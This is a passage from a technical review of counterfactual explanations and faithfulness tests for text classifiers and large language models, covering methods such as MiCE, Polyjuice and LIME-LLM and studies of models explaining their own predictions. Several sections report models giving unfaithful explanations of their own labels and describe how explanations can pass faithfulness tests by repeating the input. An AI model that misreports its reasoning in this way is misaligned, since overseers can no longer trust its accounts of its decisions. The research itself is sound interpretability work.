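| Newsgroup topics (6 labels) | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 | 37.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 | 44.0% |

High validity is unsurprising because the search continues until the label changes. The fluency measure is lenient because it averages over the whole text, and most of the words are unchanged. Minimality is the weakest result, since 17.3% of a typical-length review is about 40 words, and the reader has to guess which of these changes mattered. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to change the label, which the definition by Martens and Provost rules out.

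Smaller edits are easier to interpret. In one enthusiastic film review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the label switched from positive to negative. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed no more than 5% of the words. Relative to how often they occurred in the reviews, ratings such as 10/10 and 8/10 were among the terms MiCE removed most often to make a review negative, and 4/10 was the term it removed most often to make a review positive. This is much better evidence than the single example that the classifier relied on ratings.

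### Polyjuice: edits first, classifier later

MiCE searches for edits that change one classifier's label. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) instead generate many varied edits without using a classifier, then choose among them. They trained GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user can specify one of eight types of change, such as negation, insertion or a different quantity, and can mark where the change should go. In tests on three tasks, crowdworkers judged 76% to 86% of the edited sentences likely to have come from a native speaker.

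Polyjuice writes its edits without using the classifier, so they don't explain the classifier's behaviour until somebody runs it on them. For this reason, the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether Polyjuice's explanations are properly grounded in the model. This criticism seems too strong, because the label the classifier gives an edited sentence is a fact about the classifier, whoever wrote the sentence. Coverage does suffer, because a generator that doesn't use the classifier may never produce the edit that would expose the classifier's main weakness.

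Wu and colleagues use this independence to find and show the edits whose actual effect differs most from what a feature attribution would predict. One classifier was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, yet replacing it with "woman" in the second question changed the label. "In depression" had a high score, but replacing it with "suicidal" did not change the label. Graduate students who had seen the SHAP scores and experimented with their own edits still mispredicted the classifier's label in 45% of such cases.

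Polyjuice learns from pairs of original and edited sentences, but *TIGTEC* (2023) argues that such pairs don't exist for every classification problem. *TIGTEC* also describes an approach that adjusts a language model's internal state until the generated text changes the classifier's label. Current large language models need neither paired examples nor these adjustments because they can edit a text on request, but their edits can still fail. For example, a model asked to make a negative review positive may replace "terrible" with "poor", which reads well but leaves the label unchanged.

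### Correct labels and model labels

An edit can change the correct label, the model's label or both. The table shows one invented case of each, for a classifier that correctly labels the bridge claim "refuted" before the edit.

| What changes | Edit | Correct label afterwards | Model's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels | In the claim, 1932 becomes 1934 | Supported | Supported |
| Only the correct label | In the evidence, 1934 becomes 1932 | Supported | Refuted |
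| Only the model's label | In the claim, "opened" becomes "first opened" | Refuted | Supported |

An edit that changes both the correct label and the predicted label makes the most natural explanation. For example, "If the claim had said 1934, the label would be supported" is accurate because the bridge opened in 1934 and the classifier would label the edited claim as supported. However, this does not show that the classifier compares dates, since a classifier that had memorised the opening date would respond in the same way.

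The second edit distinguishes these possibilities, because only a classifier that compares dates would switch to "supported" when the evidence says 1932. Since the model's label stays the same, the edit is not a counterfactual explanation by the formal definition, and a search like MiCE's would discard it. It can still be the most useful edit to show a developer. Wu and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier that labels both "It is great for kids" and "It is great for no one" as positive.

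The statement "If the claim had said 'first opened', the label would be supported" describes the classifier accurately but gives a ridiculous reason for the label. The edit is an adversarial example, a small change that makes a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Wu and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind in an NLI classifier. One premise described a woman holding a baby by a window, and the hypothesis said that she was looking out of it. The correct label was neutral and stayed neutral when the hypothesis became "No woman is looking out the window", but the classifier switched to contradiction. Across 895 pairs the classifier had correctly labelled neutral, replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" produced this switch 92.8% of the time, while adding "not" or "n't" did so only about 43% of the time. Some of these switches were correct, since a negation can create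 a real contradiction, but many were not.

An edit that changes the model's label but not the correct answer can turn a wrong prediction into a right one. In a reading comprehension story from Ross and colleagues, a nervous passenger thanks a pilot for "those two trips" and then jokes that they were his first and his last. The model answered that he had flown twice, but the correct answer was "only once". After MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks" and removed the joke, the model answered correctly, which suggests that it had taken the joke literally.

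The formal definition doesn't mention the correct label, so adversarial examples satisfy it. Wachter and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations of images as essentially counterfactuals by another name. These changes are often too small to see, and Wachter and colleagues warn that an edited input has to be realistic as well as close to the original. Realism alone does not exclude adversarial examples in text, since "The bridge first opened in 1932" is good English. If a classifier has a weakness like this, a search for the smallest edit will tend to find it. An editor trained on typical words for each label will steer the search towards more sensible edits, which read better but may hide the weakness.

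### Edits written by people

People also write counterfactuals, usually to train or test classifiers rather than explain them. They rewrite a text so that its correct label changes, without using a classifier. Wu and colleagues report that this took people four to five minutes per film review in earlier research, and that people tend to overlook certain changes. For example, they readily change "great" to "not great" but may not think of changing "kids" to "no one". *AutoCAD* (2022) adds that edits by a few like-minded annotators can introduce new shortcuts for a classifier to learn.

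Wu and colleagues reduced the work by having crowdworkers label Polyjuice's edits instead of writing their own. For NLI, labeling took about 36 seconds per edit after quality checks, while writing one took about two minutes. They then kept only the edits that changed the correct label. The best NLI classifier they tested was right on 91.6% of the original pairs but only 72.3% of the edited ones. So, at least for this classifier, the correct label often changed without the model's label changing to match.

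Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with people on 76 film reviews where a human edit had also changed the classifier's label. People changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed a similar 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. The low overlap means that the same review had at least two quite different edits that changed the classifier's label. It doesn't count against MiCE, because people were trying to change the correct label, while MiCE is designed to change the classifier's.

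### Many counterfactuals for one label

A prediction usually has several equally small explanations. For the web pages that Martens and Provost studied, the search found an average of 12 to 13 explanations tied for the smallest size. The true number is probably higher, because the search stopped expanding once it had found ten explanations. Each explanation is a different set of words, and removing any one of these sets would change the page's label.

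Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved how such alternatives fit together. They define two kinds of minimal set:

- A "why" explanation is a set of features that guarantees the label as long as those features keep their values, whatever happens to the rest.
- A "why not" explanation is a set of features that can produce a different label if they change and the rest stay the same.

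The theorem is that every "why" explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the "why not" explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of each set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would mean it no longer does.

If a classifier labels a claim "refuted" whenever the years in the claim and the evidence differ, changing either year can alter the label. Each year is therefore a "why not" explanation with one feature. The only set containing a feature from each explanation is the two years together, so that set is the single "why" explanation. If a classifier labels a film review negative when it contains "awful" or "boring", and a review contains both, only changing both words alters the label. The two words therefore form one "why not" explanation with two features. Either word is enough to include a feature from that explanation, so each word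 is a "why" explanation on its own.

A reader given only one counterfactual therefore can't reconstruct the reason for the label. For example, a reader told that the label would change if the claim said 1934 doesn't learn that the year in the evidence matters just as much. With a complete list of counterfactuals, the reader could work out every sufficient reason, but compiling that list requires a logical description of the whole classifier. This is practical for a small decision tree but hardly for a large language model reading free text.

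Someone has to choose which counterfactuals to show, and the choice can mislead. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. A white student could not tell from the counterfactual that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They recommend offering several different counterfactuals, chosen partly according to what the person can change. That criterion suits a loan applicant, who may be able to earn more or borrow less. It helps little with a factual claim, because the claim's author cannot change when the bridge opened. Asking the reader for a foil is a more sensible way to narrow the choice for such claims, although it would still leave a choice between the two years.

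### Fluent edits as probes

Removing words caused no problem for the classifiers that Martens and Provost studied, because those classifiers ignored word order. Modern classifiers process whole sentences, which become ungrammatical when words are deleted. The same problem affects feature attribution methods such as LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

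*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the deleted words with new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the text with some words masked and fills the gaps without changing the other words. Half of the 20 versions are meant to preserve the label and half to change it. For those meant to change it, the instructions forbid replacing important words with synonyms. The classifier then labels each version, and a linear model turns the results into a score per word. The output is a highlight, and the counterfactuals are used only to compute the scores.

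The researchers compared the scores with words that people had marked as important in 150 texts. In the table, a random ranking of words would score 0.5, and perfect agreement scores 1. LLiMe is an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. Integrated gradients requires access to the classifier's parameters.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
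| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Keeping most of the text fixed clearly worked better than free paraphrase, probably because a paraphrase changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change mattered. The large gains over LIME are harder to interpret because LIME is a very weak baseline, doing worse than random on two of the tasks. The improvement over integrated gradients was at most 0.06, and on a second measure that gives more weight to precision, integrated gradients did better on sentiment and slightly better on hate speech.

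Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues present these results as evidence of faithfulness. The method could also pick up human judgements without learning them from the classifier, because the researchers refined its instructions using examples of important words, and Claude can already identify the words that usually matter for sentiment. A test of faithfulness would need a classifier that relies on something people would not mark, such as the ratings in film reviews.

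### Counterfactuals for prompts

A generative model has no fixed label to change, and it may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the method of Martens and Provost to such models. The adapted method runs a prompt many times and uses a classifier to score each output for a property such as toxicity. The explanation is a minimal set of words or sentences in the prompt that, when masked, brings the combined score below a chosen threshold. For the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", masking "horrible" raised GPT-2's average sentiment above zero, although many of the stories were still gloomy.

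The threshold has to suit the purpose. For sentiment, the researchers used the average over 10 outputs. For toxicity, which is rare, they generated 100 outputs and required fewer than 5 to be toxic.

OLMo, a small open model, wrote articles from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", and a classifier considered them right-leaning in 8 out of 10 runs. Masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced this to 0 out of 10, and masking "challenges" or even "to" reduced it to 1. The word "to" is unlikely to carry a political message, but the underscores that replaced it may have disrupted the headline enough to change what the model wrote. Chance probably also played a part, because the researchers had selected headlines with high scores, and some of those scores would have fallen on a second run with the same prompt.

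Goethals and colleagues therefore tested whether the words also affected articles generated from other headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations, relative to how often they occurred, and picked 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for randomly chosen headlines. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the figure fell to 31.4%. This is reasonable evidence that the words influence the slant of OLMo's articles, but they did not compare the result with the effect of replacing other words with synonyms.

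They did make that comparison in a test on story prompts, where the explanations consisted of sentences. Paraphrasing those sentences lowered the average negative sentiment score from 0.39 for the original prompts to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations.

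## Counterfactuals that models write about their own predictions

A search such as MiCE's may run a classifier hundreds of times to find one counterfactual. A large language model that labels a text can instead write the counterfactual itself, usually in three steps:

1. The model labels the input.
2. The user asks the model to edit the input so that it would give a different label.
3. The user gives the edited input to the same model in a new conversation and checks the label.

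The second step produces the explanation, and the third tests it. Unlike a search, a language model that writes its edit in one attempt can't keep trying until the label changes. If the model gives the edited input the same label as the original, the explanation is false.

### Why the test needs a new conversation

If a model is asked to make a text positive and then classifies the edited text in the same conversation, it may label the text positive only because of the earlier request, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured this effect for seven open models on six datasets. In one task, the models had to rewrite a maths problem so that their own answer would be a particular number. Gemma 2 27B gave that number for the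 rewritten problem 85% of the time when the earlier conversation was still in its context, but only 6% of the time in a new conversation.

The earlier conversation can also make the results look worse. DeepSeek-R1 32B's edits to sentences from film reviews had a validity of 92% in a new conversation but 54% in the earlier one.

One maths problem shows how these edits fail. A box weighs 2 pounds, its weight triples, it gains 2 pounds, and its weight doubles. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered that the final weight is 16 pounds. When the researchers asked for a version with the answer 25, Llama changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and Llama itself answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

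With this simple prompt, no model exceeded 13% validity on the maths problems. This test is harsh because the target is one exact number and the models had to answer without showing their working. On the film sentences, which have only two labels, six of the seven models reached at least 84%.

Madsen and colleagues had earlier tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four datasets. Llama 2 and Mistral wrote consistently valid counterfactuals only for film reviews, and Falcon did badly on all four datasets. The researchers kept only the inputs that a model had labelled correctly, so their results don't cover explanations of wrong predictions, which may be the explanations users need most.

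A counterfactual that passes the test can still be a poor explanation. Llama 2 70B gave a negative label to a review that called a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly awful. Told to make as few edits as possible, the model instead wrote a new, longer review that praised the film's "wild west atmosphere". It then labelled this review positive, so the counterfactual passed, but a reader who compares the two reviews learns almost nothing about which words produced the original label.

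### Edits that go too far or not far enough

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different, and the model answers that it would have predicted low risk at 110. Suppose blood pressure in the data ranges from 90 to 190, and the model's prediction for this patient changes to low risk at 127.

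| Proposed blood pressure | Model's label | Change, as a share of the range | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | High risk | 0.02 | None, because the edit is invalid |
| 127 | Low risk | 0.08 | 0 |
| 110 | Low risk | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The answer 110 is true, but the doctor could easily and wrongly infer that the model would still predict high risk at 120. The answer 133 is a smaller edit but false. The doctor would think that a drop of two points changes the prediction, when it takes a drop of eight.

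Excess distance measures how far a valid edit overshoots. It is the distance from the original input to the edit, minus the distance from the original input to the nearest input with the other label:

excess distance = d(x, x') − d(x, x*)

Here x* is that nearest input. For ordinary text, nobody can find x* with certainty, because there are too many possible texts to try.

### Seven models with known boundaries

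Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem with three small, artificial datasets. One describes people by age and education, and the model predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. Another describes houses by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model predicts whether they cost more than $1.5 million. The third describes patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicts heart disease. Each dataset contains all 1,600 to 1,936 combinations of its permitted values, and a template turns each combination into text. The researchers ran each model on every input, so they knew exactly where its label changed, whether or not the labels were correct.

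They measured distance as the average change across features, with each change expressed as a share of that feature's range. With four features, moving blood pressure alone from 135 to 110 would therefore give an excess distance of about 0.04, not 0.17.

They prompted the models in two ways, asking either for any revision that would change the model's answer or for the smallest such revision, with instructions for calculating its distance from the original. The table shows the averages for all seven models and the results for OpenAI's o3, the most capable of them.

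| Dataset and prompt | Validity, average | Excess distance, average | Validity, o3 | Excess distance, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Income, smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices, any edit | 96% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.42 |
| House prices, smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease, any edit | 98% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Heart disease, smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 32% | 0.02 |

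With the first prompt, the models' counterfactuals nearly always changed the predicted label but altered the inputs much more than necessary. An excess distance of 0.50 on the heart disease data is equivalent to moving all four features half their range further than needed. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This answer is valid for almost any model that predicts higher prices for larger houses, so it reveals very little about o3.

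With the second prompt, most edits were too small to change the model's prediction. The low excess distances in these rows make the models look better than they were, because they cover only the valid edits, and a small edit is most likely to be valid when the original input is already close to the decision boundary. A stricter measure is how often a model found the nearest valid input, which averaged 3% with the first prompt and 15% with the second. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

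### Why the edits miss

The task could be impossible if a model's label for the same input varied from one run to the next, because there would be no fixed boundary to find. Mayne and colleagues tested this by running Llama 3.3 70B on the income data with 50 wordings of the question and with random variation in its answers. Its labels changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 wordings. This is convincing evidence that an unstable boundary doesn't explain most of Llama's invalid edits on the simplest dataset, but Mayne and colleagues didn't repeat the check for the other models.

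The models might also have misunderstood the distance measure. In a separate test, they had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, Llama and Gemma were right 58% to 72% of the time, but the two DeepSeek reasoning models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%. Trouble with the distance measure therefore can't explain o3's failures. It may not explain much of the other models' failures either, since Gemma had the lowest score on this test but found the nearest valid input on the income data more often than any other model.

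Neither rewording the request nor random variation in the models' answers made much difference. Llama showed the same trade-off under three other distance measures.

Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models are bad at predicting their own answers. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought about house prices and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive and often referred to the boundary of some other model. They then asked it to follow a six-step plan, which included proposing at least five edits, predicting its own label for each and choosing the smallest edit that worked. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The model's predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate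 conversation.

### The effect of model size

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and a two-label version of e-SNLI (entailment or no entailment). In their regression, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to validity. The table lists validity for each size, averaged over three prompts.

| Parameters | Reviews, Llama | Reviews, Qwen | NLI, Llama | NLI, Qwen |
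|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1.5 billion | 4% | 12% | 20% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46% | 26% | 23% | 64% |
| 7 or 8 billion | 90% | 74% | 63% | 84% |
| 14 billion | – | 80% | – | 87% |
| 32 billion | – | 89% | – | 94% |
| 70 or 72 billion | 89% | 87% | 88% | 94% |

Scores rise steeply with model size and then flatten, which the average of 12 points does not show. Llama gained nothing on reviews between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, although it gained 25 points on NLI. Poor edits may not be the only cause of the smallest models' low scores, since a model that gives nearly every text the same label will fail this test even if its edits are good.

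Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report the opposite trend, that smaller models tend to write more valid counterfactuals, but their figures hardly support this. With the simple prompt, the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six datasets, and the larger Gemma model did better on four. Only the Mistral results tended to favor the smaller model.

Kalyvas and colleagues' finding appears to conflict with that of Mayne and colleagues, who saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. The choice of models explains part of the difference, because the smallest open model Mayne and colleagues studied has 27 billion parameters, a size at which the trends in the table are already fairly flat. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a similar pattern in 18 later models, scored by how well their explanations helped an observer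 predict their behaviour. Scores rose with size in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

The tasks also differ. Kalyvas and colleagues always asked for minimal changes, yet their largest models produced valid counterfactuals about 90% of the time, far above the 20% to 36% averages that Mayne and colleagues found when they asked for the smallest edit. This is probably because editing a film review doesn't require much precision. Changing "dull" to "engaging" takes a text well past the boundary, whereas choosing between 133 and 127 requires locating the boundary.

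Nobody knows whether a smaller edit to those reviews would also have changed the label. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, but they caution that this measure doesn't establish that an edit is the smallest possible. Their models could therefore be making larger edits than necessary, as o3 did. The two studies support the view that larger models are better at writing edits that work, at least up to a point, but offer little evidence that they are better at finding their own decision boundaries.

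### Asking for the important words first

One of the three prompts that Kalyvas and colleagues used made the model list the words that had caused its label, then edit only those words. This "rationale-guided" prompt produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the greatest overlap with words that people had marked as evidence, also in 15 of 20. These edits are more plausible because they look more like a human explanation.

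Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations less faithful, meaning less often valid, but validity was lower than with the basic prompt in only 9 of the 20 combinations. It was lower in 13 when compared with a prompt that kept the original prediction in the conversation. The decline was more consistent for the three largest Qwen models, whose validity fell below the basic prompt's on both tasks, by up to 11 points. The prompt therefore makes explanations look better without reliably making them more accurate, and it makes them less accurate for some of the more capable models.

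A similar prompt had equally erratic effects in experiments by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 90% to 47% on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, but raised Mistral Small 24B's from 0% to more than 70% on maths problems.

### Whether a valid edit shows self-knowledge

A model can write valid counterfactuals without special information about itself. Madsen and colleagues note that if a model imitates people well enough when labeling and editing text, its labels and edits will usually agree. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would change the label from nearly any sentiment classifier. Finding the exact blood pressure at which a particular model changes its label requires information about that model, and the models failed at this task.

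The newest model in the boundary experiments was o3, which is well behind the current frontier. More recently, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested related abilities in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was just as high (0.28) when the question was about capable AI agents in general. Frontier models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge. These questions concern general tendencies, so the result doesn't directly show how well a frontier model would locate its boundary for one patient.

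In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to the counterfactual task by asking models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer this about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either could use private information about its own workings.

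### Running the edit before showing it

A system can avoid giving users false counterfactuals by first running each edit in a new conversation. This catches 133, which doesn't change the label, but not 110, which changes it but is lower than necessary. When the edit is to a single number, a program can correct the overshoot by repeatedly halving the gap. If 135 gives high risk and 110 gives low risk, at most five more runs will find 127, provided that the label changes only once in between. Text has no such halfway points, but the model can still revise its edit in response to the result. *iFlip* (2026) uses this kind of repeated feedback and achieved a better balance of validity and minimality than the methods it was compared with. Because the final edit comes from a search, its accuracy no longer depends on the model's knowledge of itself.

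A model's counterfactuals, once checked, may also improve its other explanations. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, had Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o write a counterfactual for each review, and kept it only if the label changed. The model then compared the two versions and named the most important words in the original. To test these words, the researchers masked them, asked the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed, and checked whether the label changed. On long film reviews with three masked words, Llama's success rate was 70% with the counterfactual and 65% without it. GPT-4o's rose only from 44% to 46%. Each rate comes from 100 reviews, so Llama had five more successes with the counterfactual and GPT-4o had two more.

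## Testing whether an explanation matches the decision process

Unlike a counterfactual, a free-text rationale such as "A bridge opens only once, and this one opened in 1934" doesn't predict the model's label for any particular input, so researchers have to test it indirectly.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function F(x, y, ε, M) that maps an input x, a label y, an explanation ε and a model M to a number. The definition covers both explanations written after the label and chains of thought.

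The definition doesn't specify how to compute the number. Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanation, so each test checks for a property that a faithful explanation ought to have, such as mentioning a word that changed the label. Unfaithful explanations can have these properties too. According to Lyu and colleagues, most studies use only one test, and their results are often incompatible.

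### Adding noise until the label and rationale fail

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied T5 models that write a label and a rationale as one sequence. If a model has learned labeling and explaining as separate tasks, corrupting the input might make it worse at one without affecting the other.

T5 represents each input word as a list of numbers. The researchers added random noise to these numbers and increased its variance step by step. At each step, they counted how many labels had changed and measured the quality of the rationales. They defined quality as the gain in a second model's accuracy when it receives the rationale as well as the question.

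For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept the answer "have fun" and gave sensible reasons up to a variance of 15. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The averages for this version of CoS-E followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling fastest between 15 and 20 and the rationales least useful at 20. Results on e-SNLI and the harder CoS-E questions were similar.

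In a second test, the researchers used gradients to rank the words by how much they mattered for the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model on the masked texts. This worsened the rationales more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most for the rationale also worsened the labels.

Wiegreffe and colleagues say both properties are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is particularly easy to pass. Suppose a classifier labels claims based on the negations in them but writes rationales that compare dates. Enough noise makes the whole claim unreadable, so the label and the rationale fail together and the classifier passes. A network that labelled claims and also translated them into French would pass for the same reason, even though a translation does not explain the label.

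The masking test is harder to pass, because masking the negations would spoil this classifier's labels but leave its date comparisons intact. However, a model can use the same words in different ways to produce a label and a rationale. Both tests also give one result for a whole dataset, so they can't identify which explanations are unfaithful.

### Inserting a word that changes the label

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested individual explanations. Their counterfactual test has three steps:

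1. Insert a word or short phrase into the input and run the model again.
2. If the label changes, take the explanation that the model gives for the new label.
3. If this explanation mentions none of the inserted words, count it as unfaithful.

In one NLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model predicted neutral and explained, "Not all men are tall". When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to contradiction. That label is right because the suit is black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the color.

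The insertions came from a T5-based editor similar to MiCE's and from a random choice of adjectives and adverbs. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions. The researchers tested four explainer designs, which differed in whether one network or two produced the label and the explanation, and in whether the explanation depended on the predicted label. The table gives the range across the four designs.

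| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Inputs with an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 49–59% |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense?) | 58–63% | 43–52% |

The last column does not measure how often these models give unfaithful explanations in ordinary use, because an input counts if the search finds even one bad insertion, and a longer search would find more. None of the four designs was consistently more faithful than the others, which is further evidence that having a model explain before it predicts does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

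An explanation that fails this test may still be partly accurate. In one example, the premise describes two women having drinks at a bar. When the hypothesis changed from "Three women are at a bar" to "Three women are together at a bar", the model switched from contradiction to entailment and gave the explanation "Two women are three women". Inserting "together" may have led the model to stop distinguishing two from three. If so, the explanation, though absurd, correctly describes the last step of the process and omits only the word that triggered it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can shift the model's attention to other words, but argue that the explanation should still mention the insertion because the label changed when it was added.

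Their second test uses the reasons stated in the explanation as a new input. If those reasons are sufficient for the label, the model should predict the same label from them alone. For one pair, a model predicted neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, and the model predicted entailment. On ComVE, the researchers found unfaithful explanations for 23% to 40% of inputs. On e-SNLI, they found them for only 8% to 10%, but they could build a new input from fewer than half of the explanations in that dataset.

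### Repeating the input to pass the test

An explanation that repeats the whole input always contains the inserted word, so it never fails the counterfactual test. It can also pass the input reconstruction test. If the explanation is "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", the reconstructed input is identical to the original, so the model will give it the same label.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out this weakness of the counterfactual test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They also pointed out that the test counts an insertion only if it changes the top label, so a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count while a shift from 1% to 49% does not.

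Their repair, the correlational counterfactual test, checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. It measures the influence of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all labels y.

The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 or 0). In the bridge example, suppose that inserting "reportedly" changes the probability of refuted from 0.90 to 0.50, of supported from 0.06 to 0.10, and of not enough information from 0.04 to 0.40. The distance is ½ (0.40 + 0.04 + 0.36) = 0.40. The label is still refuted, so the original test would not count this insertion. The table adds three more invented insertions.

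| Inserted word | Shift in probabilities | Label changes? | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stone | 0.02 | No | 0 |
| officially | 0.05 | No | 0 |
| reportedly | 0.40 | No | 1 |
| supposedly | 0.60 | Yes | 1 |

The correlation between the shifts and the mentions is about 0.96. If the explanations mentioned all four words, the mentions would not vary and the correlation would be undefined, so an explanation cannot score well by repeating the input.

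The repair changed the results considerably. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with long explanations. The table shows the results for the largest model, which gave its labels before explaining them.

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the counterfactual test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
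| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA had the best result on the original test and the worst on the new one. Its explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they usually included the inserted word whether or not it mattered.

False explanations can also produce a high correlation. The program that detects mentions only searches for the word, so it counts "The word 'reportedly' was irrelevant to my prediction" as a mention. A statement that every influential word was irrelevant could therefore get a perfect score, as could a bare list of those words with no reason for the label.

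The test can also miss real influences. It inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, and if the input already contains a sufficient reason for the label, adding another reason may hardly change the probabilities.

### Long explanations, rare effects and large models

A less obvious problem with correlation is that short explanations tend to score higher. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on 75 models from 13 families. Random insertions seldom change a label, and for Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE, only 1.4% did. When influential words are this rare, mentioning unimportant words lowers the correlation more than leaving out influential ones does.

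An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's concise explanations mention 40% of the words that change the label and 5% of those that don't, while its detailed ones mention 90% and 40%. The correlation between mentioning a word and the word changing the label then depends on how common such words are:

| Words that change the label | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
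| 1% of insertions | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50% of insertions | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The ranking reverses between the two rows, even though the explanations are the same. How often an insertion changes the label depends mainly on how the researchers choose insertions, which has nothing to do with the quality of the explanations.

Siegel and colleagues therefore treat the explanation as a classifier that sorts inserted words into influential and uninfluential. They ask the model for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive. For each level of detail, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. The score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5, when mentions are no better than chance, to 1. The two sets of explanations in the example together give 0.81, regardless of how rare the influential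 words are.

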